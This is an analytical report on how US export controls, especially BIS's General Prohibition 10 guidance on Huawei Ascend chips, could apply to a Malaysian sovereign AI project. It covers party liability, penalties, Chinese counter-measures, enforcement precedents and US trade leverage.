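Suppose a Malaysian ministry pays for an AI system and Telekom Malaysia orders 910C servers from Huawei to run it. A local integrator installs the servers, a bank lends part of the price, and a software company supplies updates. Later, a Malaysian firm rents the servers' spare computing power. Suppose also that BIS can prove a violation in the chips' production and that all six parties other than Huawei have read the guidance.

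| Party | What it does | Does GP10 cover it? | A similar act that is probably outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Orders, houses and runs the chips | Plainly | Running a separate Nvidia service |
| Bank | Lends money for the purchase | Plainly | Holding the operator's ordinary account |
| System integrator | Installs and repairs the servers | Plainly | Wiring a different part of the building |
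| Ministry | Funds the project and uses the system | Arguably, or plainly if it signs the order | Setting general policy on AI |
| Software supplier | Sends updates that help the chips run | Arguably | Selling a program that never runs on them |
| Renting firm | Runs its own programs on the chips remotely | Arguably | Renting other chips from the same operator |

A bank that financed the purchase would clearly be covered, because "finance" is one of the listed acts. BIS had already issued guidance on GP10 for financial institutions, which Miller Chevalier's *Trade Compliance Flash* places in the same series as the chip guidance. A general loan to Telekom Malaysia would be a harder case and would depend on whether the bank knew what the money was for.

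The rule can apply to a ministry, because the EAR's definition of a person includes governments and their departments. Whether the ministry breaks the rule depends on its role. If it signs the purchase contract, it is ordering the chips. If it gives Telekom Malaysia a budget and leaves the purchase to the company, BIS could still call that financing, but the ministry could answer that it was paying for a service.

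The integrator handles the chips directly, so GP10 clearly applies to it, but whether the rule covers the integrator's suppliers is more doubtful. According to Lichtenbaum, BIS officials have told industry groups that GP10 would apply to anyone exporting an item for a third party to build into a server with one of these chips. On that view, a maker of power supplies or network cards could be liable without ever handling an Ascend chip. Lichtenbaum objects that such a supplier is arguably not using or servicing the chip. BIS's best answer may be that, under its guidance, GP10 can also apply to boards and servers, so supplying a part for a server might count as servicing the server.

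The officials also said that updating software on a computer with these chips counts as servicing the chips if the software supports their use. A company that maintains the driver, the program the rest of the computer uses to control the chip, would fit that description well. A company that updates a translation program would not, unless it had adapted the program for Ascend.

The renting firm never owns or touches a chip, but its calculations run on one, and GP10 forbids use "in whole or in part", so there is a reasonable case that the rule covers the firm. The firm could reply that it bought a service and that the operator is the one using the chips. The rule would also apply only if the firm knew which chips it was renting. For the same reason, it would not cover an official who types a question into the finished system without knowing what hardware produces the answer.

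### Does the testing exception protect Malaysia's evaluation?

Bloomberg's sources said Malaysia was evaluating Huawei's hardware. In its guidance, BIS promised not to pursue parties that obtain a chip "solely" for technical analysis or evaluation. This exception may not cover Malaysia's evaluation, because it applies only if the purpose is to establish the capabilities of "an individual IC", meaning a single chip.

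A Malaysian buyer would need no exception to read Huawei's specifications or compare bids, because neither involves obtaining or using a chip. Testing one 910C would be legally safe but would tell Malaysia little about Huawei's 384-chip machine, whose performance depends on how quickly its chips exchange data. Testing a whole machine would be hard to fit within the words "individual IC", and a pilot that processed real government files would not be solely an evaluation.

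The exception does not clearly cover a trial run over the internet on chips in a Huawei data centre. It protects parties that *obtain* a chip, and a remote tester uses one without obtaining it. But BIS would be unlikely to pursue a short trial of that kind.

The exception is also only a promise by BIS about its own enforcement. It does not make the test lawful, and BIS could withdraw it by changing the guidance.

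Opening a chip and publishing the results might satisfy BIS but also anger the Chinese government. In October 2025, China put TechInsights, the Canadian firm that had found Taiwanese dies inside the 910C, on its Unreliable Entity List, which restricts a company's dealings with China. The commerce ministry gave general reasons for that round of listings, including helping foreign governments to suppress Chinese companies.

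### Can guidance forbid anything?

One objection is that BIS issued guidance, not a regulation. Guidance cannot create a new ban, so listing Ascend chips in it does not by itself make them illegal.

This objection is correct but helps a buyer less than it seems to, because the prohibition is in the regulation, and BIS presents the guidance as notice of facts that trigger it. If a violation did occur, the buyer's liability would come from GP10. The objection has more force against summaries that treat the chips as banned outright, and against any attempt to punish a buyer based only on the presumption. BIS could have avoided the argument by writing a regulation, which would not have been especially slow because Congress has exempted export controls from most of the usual public consultation requirements.

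The objection is stronger against BIS's broad reading of "servicing". Officials gave that reading in conversations with industry groups, so a Malaysian company may have no published text to consult. Lichtenbaum calls the reading's legal basis "unclear" and suggests that BIS publish the interpretation officially and explain its reasoning. BIS does not appear to have done so.

BIS can point to the aircraft list, in which it treated refuelling as covered. If fuelling an aircraft counts as servicing it, keeping a chip's software working could too. But a chip needs electricity as an aircraft needs fuel, so by the same reasoning Malaysia's national power company would be servicing the chips. BIS would probably not want to go that far, and nobody seems to have suggested it.

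### Can the United States regulate a sale between two other countries?

A Chinese company would be selling a Chinese product to a Malaysian company. Crowell & Moring told clients that the restrictions apply even to foreigners whose only link to the United States is the American tools that BIS says were used to make the chips.

BIS has long and consistently claimed this kind of reach. An older section of the EAR on goods taken illegally to Libya, *Activities involving items that may have been illegally exported*, restates GP10 as binding every person, "including a non-U.S. Third Party". But other countries do not have to accept this claim.

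The European Community resisted a similar US claim in 1982, when the Reagan administration tried to stop companies in Europe from supplying a Soviet gas pipeline with equipment based on American technology. The Community argued that goods and technology have no nationality, so the United States could not use them to claim authority over the people who held them. A Dutch court ordered the local subsidiary of an American company to deliver equipment for the Soviet Union despite the ban, and the United States lifted the measures that November.

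The American claim is stronger against a chip factory than against a buyer. A factory that buys American machines or licenses American software usually agrees by contract to follow US export rules, whereas a Malaysian buyer has made no such agreement. BIS replies that the buyer knows the chip comes from a violation, and so is at fault in the same way as someone who knowingly buys stolen goods. But most countries agree on what theft is, and they do not agree that a delivery between two companies in China needs US permission.

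GP10 is American law, and BIS's statement that it applies in Malaysia does not make it Malaysian law. In practice, American authorities may act against a buyer wherever they have the power to, and many companies obey for that reason, whatever they think of the legal argument. TNW wrote in September 2026 that no government had yet tested the claim by publicly refusing to comply.

### Malaysia's position

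Malaysia has not refused publicly either. In the fullest official statement so far, issued on 21 May 2025, the trade ministry (MITI) favoured multilateral rules and did not say whether American rules on Chinese chips apply in Malaysia.

Malaysian ministers have been blunter about sanctions. Home affairs minister Saifuddin Nasution said in May 2024, after a visit by US Treasury officials, that Malaysia recognises only UN Security Council sanctions. Export controls are not sanctions, so his statement does not settle whether Malaysia accepts GP10, but the same principle would lead Malaysia to reject it.

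Malaysia's main export control law, the Strategic Trade Act of 2010, covers goods leaving or passing through the country and people who broker trade in such goods. It does not regulate which chips a company may use in Malaysia.

In November 2026 the Malaysian government said that data centres must comply with American chip rules, CNA reported, but those rules concern American chips. A country can accept US conditions on American goods, because the seller could otherwise withhold them, without accepting that the United States may set conditions on Chinese goods. Malaysia's statements and conduct are consistent with that distinction, though no minister appears to have stated it explicitly.

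### China's reply

Two days after BIS issued the guidance, He Yongqian, a spokeswoman for China's commerce ministry, called it a typical example of "unilateral bullying", according to *US curbs on Chinese chips slammed* (Zhong, 2025). On 21 May the ministry also claimed that the United States was violating international law and depriving other countries of the right to develop advanced chips and AI, China Daily (2025) reported.

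The ministry gave its warning about the Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law of 2021 the same day. Geopolitechs' *China Invokes its Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law in Chip War* traces the threat to Article 12, which forbids any organisation or individual to carry out another country's discriminatory measures against Chinese companies.

Like BIS, the ministry hedged. It said that the American measures were *suspected* of being discriminatory and that people who followed them *might* be liable. Both governments issued worldwide warnings about possible violations without naming a violator.

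China has since considerably strengthened its rules. In September 2025 its commerce ministry, MOFCOM, opened an investigation into whether US chip measures discriminate against China. The State Council, China's cabinet, issued two decrees in April 2026.

China's supply chain decree of 7 April, Decree 834, lets Chinese officials investigate foreign companies that break off normal dealings with Chinese companies or discriminate against them, according to Debevoise's *China's New Blocking and Supply Chain Regulations* (2026). Officials can then restrict a foreign company's trade with China and its staff's entry to the country.

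China's Decree 835, of 13 April, targets laws like GP10. The Ministry of Justice can declare a foreign measure to be unlawful extraterritorial jurisdiction, after which nobody may implement it or help others do so. Chinese companies can sue those who do. Officials can also put foreigners on a new Malicious Entity List, whose penalties include asset freezes and transaction bans. Morgan Lewis' *China Issues New Regulations on Countering Foreign Extraterritorial Jurisdiction* (2026) adds that the decree refers to possible criminal liability for individuals.

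The decree also weakens China's objection in principle, because in it Beijing claims a legal reach similar to the one it condemns. The decree asserts Chinese jurisdiction over acts with an "appropriate connection" to China, a phrase it does not define. Morgan Lewis warns that this may include decisions made abroad.

The Chinese government began using these powers quickly. Debevoise's *China Triggers Its Counter-Sanctions and Anti-Extraterritorial Jurisdiction Regulations* (2026) describes two cases in May 2026:

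- On 2 May the commerce ministry used older rules, from 2021, to forbid compliance with US sanctions on five Chinese refineries. The order bound Chinese companies, the Chinese subsidiaries of foreign ones, and foreigners in China.
- On 15 May the justice ministry used Decree 835 against a European Union investigation of Nuctech, a Chinese maker of security equipment. This announcement was addressed to everyone, and so might apply outside China.

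The justice ministry used the decree against European subsidy investigations again on 19 August, according to CMS's *State Council Decree 835*. It does not appear to have made a similar declaration about the May 2025 chip guidance. Until it does, the main ban in Decree 835 would not apply to a Malaysian company that follows the guidance, though Decree 834 and the Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law still could.

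### The bind for companies in both markets

A Malaysian integrator that sells Nvidia servers in Johor and has an office in Shenzhen would risk breaking GP10 if it installed Ascend chips, and Chinese law if it told Huawei that it was declining the work because of BIS's guidance. The Shenzhen office would be more exposed than the rest of the business, since Chinese authorities can inspect it, fine it and restrict its staff.

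BIS tells buyers to check with their supplier that the chip had American authorisation, but asking could breach China's Decree 834, which restricts the gathering of information about Chinese supply chains. Debevoise thinks the decree is unlikely to cover ordinary due diligence, though it advises companies to word their requests carefully. American officials are more worried, and warned in a joint advisory of 30 November 2026 that due diligence and audits could bring penalties under the decree, according to *US warns firms of six Chinese decrees* (Stan, 2026).

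According to China Money Network's *U.S. Agencies Warn of Heightened China Business Risks* (2026), the advisory also said that American companies should not have to choose between obeying US law and protecting themselves from Chinese retaliation. A Malaysian company could make the same complaint about both the US and Chinese governments.

The US and China both allow exemptions, but they would be hard to get. A buyer of Ascend chips could ask BIS for a waiver, but BIS would probably refuse. Only Chinese citizens and organisations may apply for an exemption under China's Decree 835, so the integrator's Shenzhen subsidiary would qualify but its Malaysian parent would not.

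Law firms disagree about how serious the threat of Chinese countermeasures is. Debevoise wrote in April 2026 that China had used its existing countermeasures relatively rarely. The same month, Morgan Lewis called enforcement "highly active" and counted 67 additions to the Unreliable Entity List in 2025, compared with three in 2024. It also cited a lawsuit under the Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law that settled for 99.7 million yuan. The numbers support Morgan Lewis's view that enforcement is increasing, but most of the companies listed in 2025 were American, many of them in defence. None is known to be a Southeast Asian company that simply declined to buy Huawei's chips.

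A company that does not want the chips is safest declining them for ordinary commercial reasons, provided those reasons are genuine. Neither country's rules require it to buy a product that is slower or more expensive than a rival's. Debevoise similarly advises companies to revise contract termination clauses that explicitly mention foreign sanctions.

The legal risk under Chinese rules also depends on timing. If Huawei lost Malaysia's second tender on price, China would have little basis for a legal complaint. If Telekom Malaysia signed a contract and then cancelled it because of the American guidance, it would be dropping a Chinese supplier to comply with foreign export controls, which Morgan Lewis considers the riskiest thing a company can do under those rules.

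## Who could be punished, and how severely?

If BIS proved its case, it could fine a Malaysian buyer of Huawei's Ascend chips up to twice the value of the order, and an American court could send a manager to prison for up to 20 years. BIS does not appear to have punished anyone for using an Ascend chip since it issued its guidance in May 2025. The bigger danger for an operator such as Telekom Malaysia is that the US government could cut it off from American goods. That would require less evidence than a fine and could cost the company more.

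### The penalties on paper

Most of the penalties are in BIS's *Part 764*, the enforcement part of the EAR. The Entity List, which is in a different part, can work as a punishment, although it is not formally one.

| Measure | Maximum | What the US side must show |
|---|---|---|
| Administrative fine | $374,474 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is higher, for each violation | A violation, including the buyer's knowledge, is more likely than not |
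| Criminal penalty | $1 million for each violation, and 20 years in prison for an individual | A wilful violation, beyond reasonable doubt |
| Denial of export privileges | As long as the order states, or up to 10 years after certain convictions | A violation or a conviction |
| Temporary denial order | 180 days, renewable | A violation is imminent or under way |
| Entity List | No time limit | Reasonable cause to believe the company acts against US security or foreign policy interests |

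The U.S. Code sets the fixed sum for an administrative fine at $300,000, and BIS normally adjusts it for inflation every January. The current figure, from BIS's *Penalties*, dates from January 2025. According to Baker McKenzie's *US Inflation Adjustment for Federal Civil Monetary Penalties Nixed for 2026* (2026), it did not rise in 2026 because a government shutdown stopped officials from publishing the inflation data needed for the adjustment.

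An administrative case usually starts with a proposed charging letter, which lists the alleged violations and a suggested penalty and gives the company 30 days to respond, as Taiwan News explains. Most companies then settle, but one that refuses can make BIS prove its case before an administrative law judge. BIS can fine many exporters without showing that they knew they were doing anything wrong, but the GP10 offence requires knowledge, so BIS would have to prove it against a chip buyer.

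Prosecutors would also have to prove that the person acted "wilfully", which American courts generally take to mean knowing that the conduct was unlawful. A Malaysian manager could say they believed that American law did not apply to a sale between a Chinese company and a Malaysian one, but BIS addressed its guidance to companies abroad, which would make that harder to believe. The $1 million criminal fine is small compared with the price of a large purchase, but a general federal law lets courts impose fines of up to twice the gain or loss from an offence.

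BIS can issue a temporary denial order without first hearing from the company. Such an order could suit a case against a chip user, because continuing to run the chips in a data centre might count as an ongoing violation.

An Entity Listing requires the least evidence. A committee from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments decides, and it does not have to find that anyone broke the export rules. It could, for example, list a Malaysian operator for putting military data on Huawei machines without proving who made the chips or with what equipment.

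### A worked example: a $240 million order

A hypothetical Telekom Malaysia order of 12,000 Ascend 910Cs would cost $240 million at $20,000 each, the price implied by Skyvast's 2025 budget. That is about half of the $494 million that Deccan Chronicle gives for the whole project.

12,000 × $20,000 = $240 million

2 × $240 million = $480 million

The maximum administrative fine for the purchase would therefore be $480 million, or about 1.9 billion ringgit, which is roughly Telekom Malaysia's net profit for 2024. Splitting the order into ten deliveries of $24 million would not change the total, because each would carry a maximum fine of $48 million. BIS could seek a larger fine by charging the order, the financing and the use of the chips as separate violations.

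The fixed sum applies only to transactions worth less than about $187,000. A local firm that knowingly repaired the servers for $20,000 could face a fine of up to $374,474, nearly 19 times what it earned.

Fines are often well below the maximum, particularly for companies that report themselves. But the discount for self-reporting applies only if the company comes forward before the US government has learned of the conduct from another source and opened an inquiry. Telekom Malaysia might be too late, since Bloomberg has already reported the plan.

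A House bill would raise the maximum to $1.2 million or four times the value of the transaction, according to the Office of Congressman Keith Self's *Congressman Keith Self Introduces Bill to Strengthen Enforcement* (2025). The limit in the example would then be $960 million. A House committee approved the bill by 44 votes to 0 in April 2026, according to Congress Docket's *H.R. 5853* (2025). A Republican and a Democrat have introduced a version in the Senate. The legislation was still pending in September, according to CSIS's *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties* (2026).

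### Why a cut-off could cost more than the fine

A standard denial order bars a company from taking part in any transaction subject to the EAR, and bars everyone else from such transactions with it. For Telekom Malaysia, this would cover far more than AI chips. A telephone and internet company needs routers, servers, software updates and spare parts, and many of these are American or contain enough American technology to fall under the EAR. Telekom Malaysia's existing AI service runs on Nvidia chips, so the company could no longer expand the service or easily repair it.

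A denial order can damage a company quickly. BIS imposed one on the Chinese telecommunications company ZTE in April 2018, after finding that it had made false statements about an earlier settlement. Within a month ZTE announced that it had stopped its main operations because it could not get American components. BIS lifted the order in July, after ZTE paid a $1 billion penalty and put another $400 million in escrow.

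ZTE made equipment, so it needed a constant supply of parts. A network operator could keep running for longer on what it already had. But Telekom Malaysia's revenue is about 11.7 billion ringgit ($2.9 billion) a year, so a cut-off that cost it just a sixth of one year's sales would match the maximum fine in the example.

An Entity Listing would be somewhat milder than a standard denial order, because suppliers could still apply for licences and BIS could approve some of them. BIS can also write a narrower denial order, and it would have good reason to do so here, since a full cut-off could disrupt a national telephone network and the American companies in Malaysia that depend on it.

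### Who is within reach?

**The Malaysian state** would be the hardest to punish. BIS could in theory fine a ministry, but American law protects most property of foreign states from seizure, so BIS would have trouble collecting. It would be easier to put a ministry or agency on the Entity List, as BIS did to police bodies in Xinjiang, China, in 2019.

**Telekom Malaysia** has less protection. It would find it hard to claim state immunity because it is a listed company and its largest state shareholder, the sovereign wealth fund Khazanah, owns only about a fifth of it. Malaysian courts would probably not help collect the fine, since courts rarely enforce another country's penalties. But BIS can make payment a condition of a company's export licences and privileges for up to two years, and it could respond to non-payment with a denial order, which would cut off the company's access to American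 goods.

**Individual managers** face the harshest penalty in law but would be fairly safe in Malaysia. Its extradition treaty with the United States covers only conduct that is a serious crime in both countries, and using a Chinese chip is not a crime in Malaysia. Travelling abroad would be riskier. Canada arrested Huawei's finance chief, Meng Wanzhou, at Vancouver airport in 2018 at the United States' request, and she could not go home for almost three years. But the American charges against her were for fraud, which is also a crime in Canada. Canada might not extradite someone for using an illegally made chip either.

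**Contractors** that install both Huawei and American servers could lose much of their business under a denial order. **Banks** need fewer American goods, but they may have more money in the United States. Maybank, Malaysia's largest bank, has a branch in New York, so the American authorities could collect a fine from it far more easily than from a local contractor.

**American suppliers** are the easiest to punish because their staff, property and licences are in the United States. The Defense Department can also suspend a company from government contracts over export violations. Lichtenbaum advises American companies to find out whether their customers use advanced Chinese chips and to get confirmation that those customers comply with the EAR. A supplier that follows this advice may ask Telekom Malaysia which chips are in its data centres, and might refuse to sell to it even if BIS never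 opens a case.

### Has BIS punished anyone for using the chips?

There appears to be no public fine, denial order, prosecution or Entity List addition under the May 2025 guidance for buying or using an Ascend chip. BIS did add companies to the Entity List in November 2026, but those additions were over diverted Nvidia chips.

David Peters, BIS's head of enforcement, described the bureau's main recent cases to a House subcommittee in February 2026. None of the companies he named in his testimony, *Strengthening Export Control Enforcement* (2026), was accused of using Chinese chips. Kharon (2026), a research firm that tracks sanctions and trade risks, found that almost every chip export case in BIS's burst of enforcement early that year involved sending items to SMIC.

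This record alone is weak evidence that buyers in Malaysia are safe. The guidance is less than two years old, and export cases often take longer. Huawei has also supplied so few Ascend chips abroad that BIS has had hardly anyone outside China to punish.

Many Chinese companies openly use Ascend chips. BIS appears not to have punished them, although the guidance applies to them too and some of them depend on American goods. It may have wanted to protect the trade truce with Beijing, or to avoid a ban it could not enforce against so many companies. Neither reason would necessarily protect a single buyer in Malaysia, which BIS could much more easily punish as a warning to others.

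The closest case to the Ascend chips is the Commerce Department's investigation of TSMC over its work for Sophgo. Reuters reported in April 2025, citing unnamed sources, that TSMC could have to pay $1 billion or more to settle (summarised in Cao, 2025, *TSMC Could Face $1B or More Fine From US Investigation*). That is about twice the $500 million of wafers that SemiAnalysis believed Huawei had obtained through Sophgo, so it fits the formula for the maximum fine. TSMC said it had complied with the rules and was cooperating, and no penalty appears to have been made public since.

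A settlement with TSMC would matter to Malaysian buyers because it could establish that TSMC's dies had reached Huawei illegally. BIS would then have proof, rather than a presumption, that at least some 910Cs involved a violation.

### What comparable companies paid

Bosch is the best recent comparison because it is a German company and its goods were not American. Between 2020 and 2024 it sold Huawei about $72.4 million of sensors and automotive software without a licence, according to BIS's *Robert Bosch GmbH (Bosch) To Pay $36 Million Penalty to BIS* (2026). Bosch reported itself and agreed to pay $36.2 million, which was half the value of the goods and about a quarter of the maximum penalty. BIS suspended about a tenth of the agreed penalty because Bosch was also giving up profits to the Justice Department, which declined to prosecute.

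BIS applied the same kind of reasoning to Bosch's sensors as it does to Ascend chips. Bosch made most of the sensor models in Germany with machines from another non-American company. According to BIS's *Order Relating to Robert Bosch GmbH* (2026), the foreign direct product rule covered the sensors because those machines were a product of American technology and essential to production.

According to the order, an employee in Germany wrongly told Bosch's managers in August 2020 that products with less than 25% American content were unaffected. The managers relied on that advice for years, although three suppliers warned the company that the rule could apply to its sales to Huawei. Telekom Malaysia would find it harder to claim confusion, because BIS has publicly named the exact chip the Malaysian company was reportedly considering.

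But Bosch was selling to Huawei, not buying from it, and BIS could identify the machines because Bosch cooperated. Huawei and SMIC would have no reason to give BIS the same help against a Malaysian customer.

Applied Materials, an American maker of chipmaking equipment, fared much worse. In February 2026 the company and its South Korean subsidiary agreed to pay $252 million, the statutory maximum, for 56 shipments to SMIC worth about $126 million, according to Fenwick's *Applied Materials Pays $252 Million Penalty*. BIS also imposed a three-year denial order but suspended it, so it takes effect only if the company breaks the settlement.

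A third company, the American disk-drive maker Seagate, agreed in 2023 to pay $300 million after it and its Singapore affiliate sold Huawei about $1.1 billion of drives. The penalty was larger than the one Applied Materials paid, but only about 14% of the maximum.

All three companies were sellers. The closest precedent for punishing users is the Russian aircraft case, in which BIS put temporary denial orders on Aeroflot, Utair and Azur Air in April 2022. The orders made it illegal for others to supply the airlines with parts and services subject to the EAR. BIS could do this without winning a contested case or collecting any money from the airlines.

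### How likely is a penalty?

If Telekom Malaysia bought the chips, the chance of a large fine within the next two years would probably be well under one in ten. BIS would have to prove an illegal step in production that it has so far only presumed, and doing that for SMIC-made chips would be difficult without help from inside China. Washington also wants Telekom Malaysia to buy American AI hardware, and a fine might push the company closer to Huawei.

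BIS also has limited resources. Its enforcement arm had $87 million in the 2025 financial year, and Peters told Congress that its staff were "spread thin", though lawmakers had recently given it more money. He said BIS was concentrating on cases likely to deter others. That could make Malaysia a more likely target, because punishing the first foreign government project to choose Ascend chips would warn other potential buyers.

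An Entity Listing or a temporary denial order is more likely than a fine, because BIS could act quickly and would need less proof. Officials would probably threaten either measure before imposing it, and an early enough threat might persuade Malaysia to choose another supplier. If BIS wanted a test case with less harm to diplomatic relations, it could start with a small contractor or a reseller instead of the national telephone company.

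## What other pressure could Washington apply, and how exposed is Malaysia?

The US government's strongest leverage is its control over American AI chips, on which Malaysia's data centre industry depends. Since 19 November 2026, suppliers have needed a US licence to send advanced AI chips to companies in Malaysia that have no American parent. Washington could also raise tariffs on Malaysian goods or make a better offer than Huawei's. It tightened chip supplies and proposed new tariffs in November, but its stated reasons did not involve Huawei, and there is no public evidence that it meant either as a reprisal for the sovereign AI project.

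### The remote-access rule

Until November 2026, Chinese companies that could not buy Nvidia's best chips could still rent them abroad. BIS had advised in 2009 and again in 2014 that providing computing power over the internet was not subject to the EAR, according to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). So a company in Shenzhen could train a model on chips in Johor without anyone shipping a chip to China.

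The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) closed much of that gap. A supplier now needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. An operator that takes on such customers later also needs a licence, even if its chips arrived legally.

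The limit is 12 million points of total processing performance, the measure BIS also uses to sort chips into 3A090. An Nvidia H200 scores about 15,840 and a B200 about 36,000, so a data centre reaches the limit with surprisingly few chips:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,840 ≈ 758 H200s

12,000,000 ÷ 36,000 ≈ 333 B200s

Operators cannot easily avoid the limit by spreading customers across several buildings, because BIS adds together data centres that share work over a network, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains. BIS exempted the recommendation systems that online shops and social media companies use. Data centres that already served Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence.

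Another part of the rule affects Malaysia more directly. Suppliers need a licence to send advanced chips to Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, or to transfer them within those countries, whoever the final customer is. BIS chose these five countries because it sees a higher than normal risk that chips sent there will end up elsewhere. Companies with American headquarters or an American parent are exempt if the supplier reports the shipment. Microsoft can therefore keep filling its Malaysian data centres, but Telekom Malaysia needs BIS's approval to expand its Nvidia-based AI service or to build the sovereign cloud with Nvidia chips.

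BIS's summary of the rule gives the risk of diversion as the reason for the licence requirement and does not mention Huawei. The four other countries on the list are not known to be planning a purchase like Malaysia's. The press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), says the aim was to stop anyone from using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions. The US government had also been considering limits on chip sales to Malaysia since at least May 2025, well before Bloomberg reported the Huawei plan.

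### Does the rule also cover Huawei's chips?

The rule may still help BIS against a Malaysian buyer of the Ascend 910C. Before November, the buyer's lawyer could argue that the advanced computing rule stopped applying once a 910C left China for Malaysia, because BIS was not enforcing the diffusion rule, which had extended the advanced computing rule worldwide. In November BIS formally cancelled most of the diffusion rule but kept that extension, according to Morrison Foerster.

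The new licence requirement for Malaysia applies to chips in 3A090, which include the 910C. BIS could therefore argue that Huawei needs an American licence to deliver one to Malaysia. Delivering one without a licence would then itself be a violation, and BIS would no longer have to prove that somebody had broken the rules while making the chip. It would still have to show that the makers had used the relevant American software or equipment.

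BIS does not appear to have made this argument in public, and the rule may not have been written with Huawei in mind. But the argument follows fairly directly from the rule's text and from BIS's position in the May 2025 guidance. It would also make waiting for a newer model such as the Ascend 950 even less useful as a legal precaution.

The rule contains the closest thing to an official list of ways Washington could put further pressure on Malaysia. BIS says it will watch for countries that "tolerate evasion" of the rule and will consider import restrictions, new licence requirements and a lower status in the US export control system. It may also add foreign companies to the Entity List. The threat concerns chips or computing power reaching China. Washington could extend it to unlicensed Ascend deliveries, but Malaysia could reasonably answer that running a government system for its own officials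 gives China no computing power.

### Could BIS make Nvidia licences depend on dropping Huawei?

BIS can attach conditions to the licences it approves, so it could require Telekom Malaysia to keep Huawei hardware out of a data centre, or out of the company's AI business altogether. Nobody has reported such a condition in Malaysia.

Something similar happened in the United Arab Emirates, where the AI company G42 had used Huawei equipment and wanted better access to American chips. Its chief executive said in December 2023 that it was phasing out Chinese hardware to keep its American partners. Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in the company the following April, after negotiations that involved the US government. American officials had leverage because they controlled access to chips that G42 wanted more than Huawei equipment. That leverage did not depend on General Prohibition 10 or on proof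 that anyone had made a chip illegally.

Malaysia would be harder to persuade this way because Telekom Malaysia's cloud already uses Huawei technology, which the company could not remove quickly. Malaysia could more easily accept a condition that covered only new AI systems.

### The Megaspeed listings

On 23 November 2026, BIS added Megaspeed International, a Singapore company that rents out computing power, and six related companies to the Entity List. The news reached Malaysia the next day. According to Bloomberg figures cited in *Megaspeed on US blacklist* (Liang, 2026), Megaspeed imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware through its affiliates between 2023 and November 2025, more than nine times the value of Malaysia's sovereign AI project.

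Three of the seven companies are in Malaysia: MSFusion, Speedmatrix and PT Megaspeed International. The other four are Megaspeed, its parent Swiftdata, a Thai subsidiary and Apex Enterprise Solutions. Apex, a Singapore company owned by the Chinese technology group Alibaba, had a financial arrangement with Speedmatrix.

BIS cited a "significant risk" that the companies were or would become involved in diverting advanced chips. It did not say that any diversion had taken place, as Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) points out. BIS will by default refuse licences to supply the seven companies. Megaspeed has denied the allegations against it, and Alibaba said Apex had never diverted restricted chips.

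The listings are very unlikely to have been a response to the Huawei plan, because the Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024, before Anwar announced the sovereign cloud and before Skyvast launched its project with Ascend chips. In June 2025, Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed, and American agents inspected one of the company's sites with the Singapore authorities. The case became much more prominent in November 2026, when Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, briefly resigned after reports of a relationship with a former Megaspeed executive.

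The listings still matter to Telekom Malaysia because they show that BIS will use the Entity List against companies in Malaysia, and that a risk is enough to justify a listing. Officials did not have to wait for the Justice Department to finish its criminal investigation.

### The trade agreement of October 2025

Anwar and President Trump signed the Agreement on Reciprocal Trade in Kuala Lumpur on 26 October 2025. The United States set its general tariff on Malaysian goods at 19%, with exemptions for some products. Malaysia opened its market to more American goods and made unusually broad promises on economic security.

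The agreement commits Malaysia to cooperate in regulating trade in sensitive technology, to align with American export controls and to stop its companies from undermining them. It also commits Malaysia to work with Washington towards restricting Malaysian nationals' dealings with parties on the Entity List, which include Huawei. A separate article calls for Malaysia to adopt measures equivalent to American restrictions on imports from other countries where the two governments share a security concern.

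Washington could argue that these promises cover the Ascend chips, because General Prohibition 10 is one of the American export controls and a state-backed order from Huawei would be hard to reconcile with restricting dealings with a listed company. Malaysia could answer that it promised cooperation, not a ban, and that an export control concerns what leaves a country. It could add that its own export law does not regulate which chips a company may install. Because Malaysia signed the text, it gives American negotiators a stronger argument than the May 2025 guidance does, but it does not clearly forbid the purchase.

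It is also uncertain whether the agreement is binding. It was to take effect only after each government told the other that it had completed its legal procedures, and neither appears to have announced that step. In February 2026 the US Supreme Court ruled that the global tariffs Trump had imposed under emergency powers were illegal. Malaysia had negotiated to reduce those tariffs, so it had much less reason to carry out its side of the deal. Malaysian ministers still refer to the deal when it helps them, particularly on tariffs.

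### The new tariff threat

Trump's officials replaced the illegal tariffs with duties under Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which lets the US Trade Representative act against foreign trade practices it finds unfair. Malaysia has faced a 10% duty under measures on forced labour since 24 July 2026, according to The Star's *Malaysia among 17 economies subject to lower 10% US Section 301 tariff* (2026). This is the programme's lower rate, and Malaysia keeps it only if it carries out the labour reforms it promised, as Yusof (2026) reported in *Why Malaysia's 10% US tariff advantage may be short lived*.

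In November, the US Trade Representative proposed more duties after an eight-month investigation of excess industrial capacity in 16 trading partners, according to The News International's *Which Asian nations have reached trade agreements with Trump?* (2026). The Star's *US proposes new tariffs on China a week after Trump-Xi summit* (2026) reported that 14 economies could face increases of 15 to 20%.

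Malaysia has until the first quarter of 2027 to contest the proposal. Malaysiakini (2026) summed up the complaint of the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, as "You promised us 19pct". He argued that Malaysia should benefit from having been one of the first countries to sign a deal, and he wants the total on Malaysian goods to stay at or below 19%, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Kadar tarif* (2026). If the new duty came on top of the existing one, even an increase of 15 points would bring the total to 25%. Johari would have to negotiate the increase down to 9 points to stay within 19%.

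Neither investigation is about AI chips, and there are no reports that American negotiators have mentioned Huawei in these talks. But they could do so without putting it in writing, and the timing would suit them because Malaysia will be asking for a lower tariff in the same months that it may be choosing a supplier.

Malaysia exported nearly 200 billion ringgit of goods to the United States in 2024, so one extra percentage point of duty on all of them would come to about 2 billion ringgit a year, the price of the entire sovereign AI project. The proposed increase is much more than one point. Malaysia's cost would be lower than the full duty, because American importers would bear part of it and earlier tariffs exempted many electronics, a large part of what Malaysia sells.

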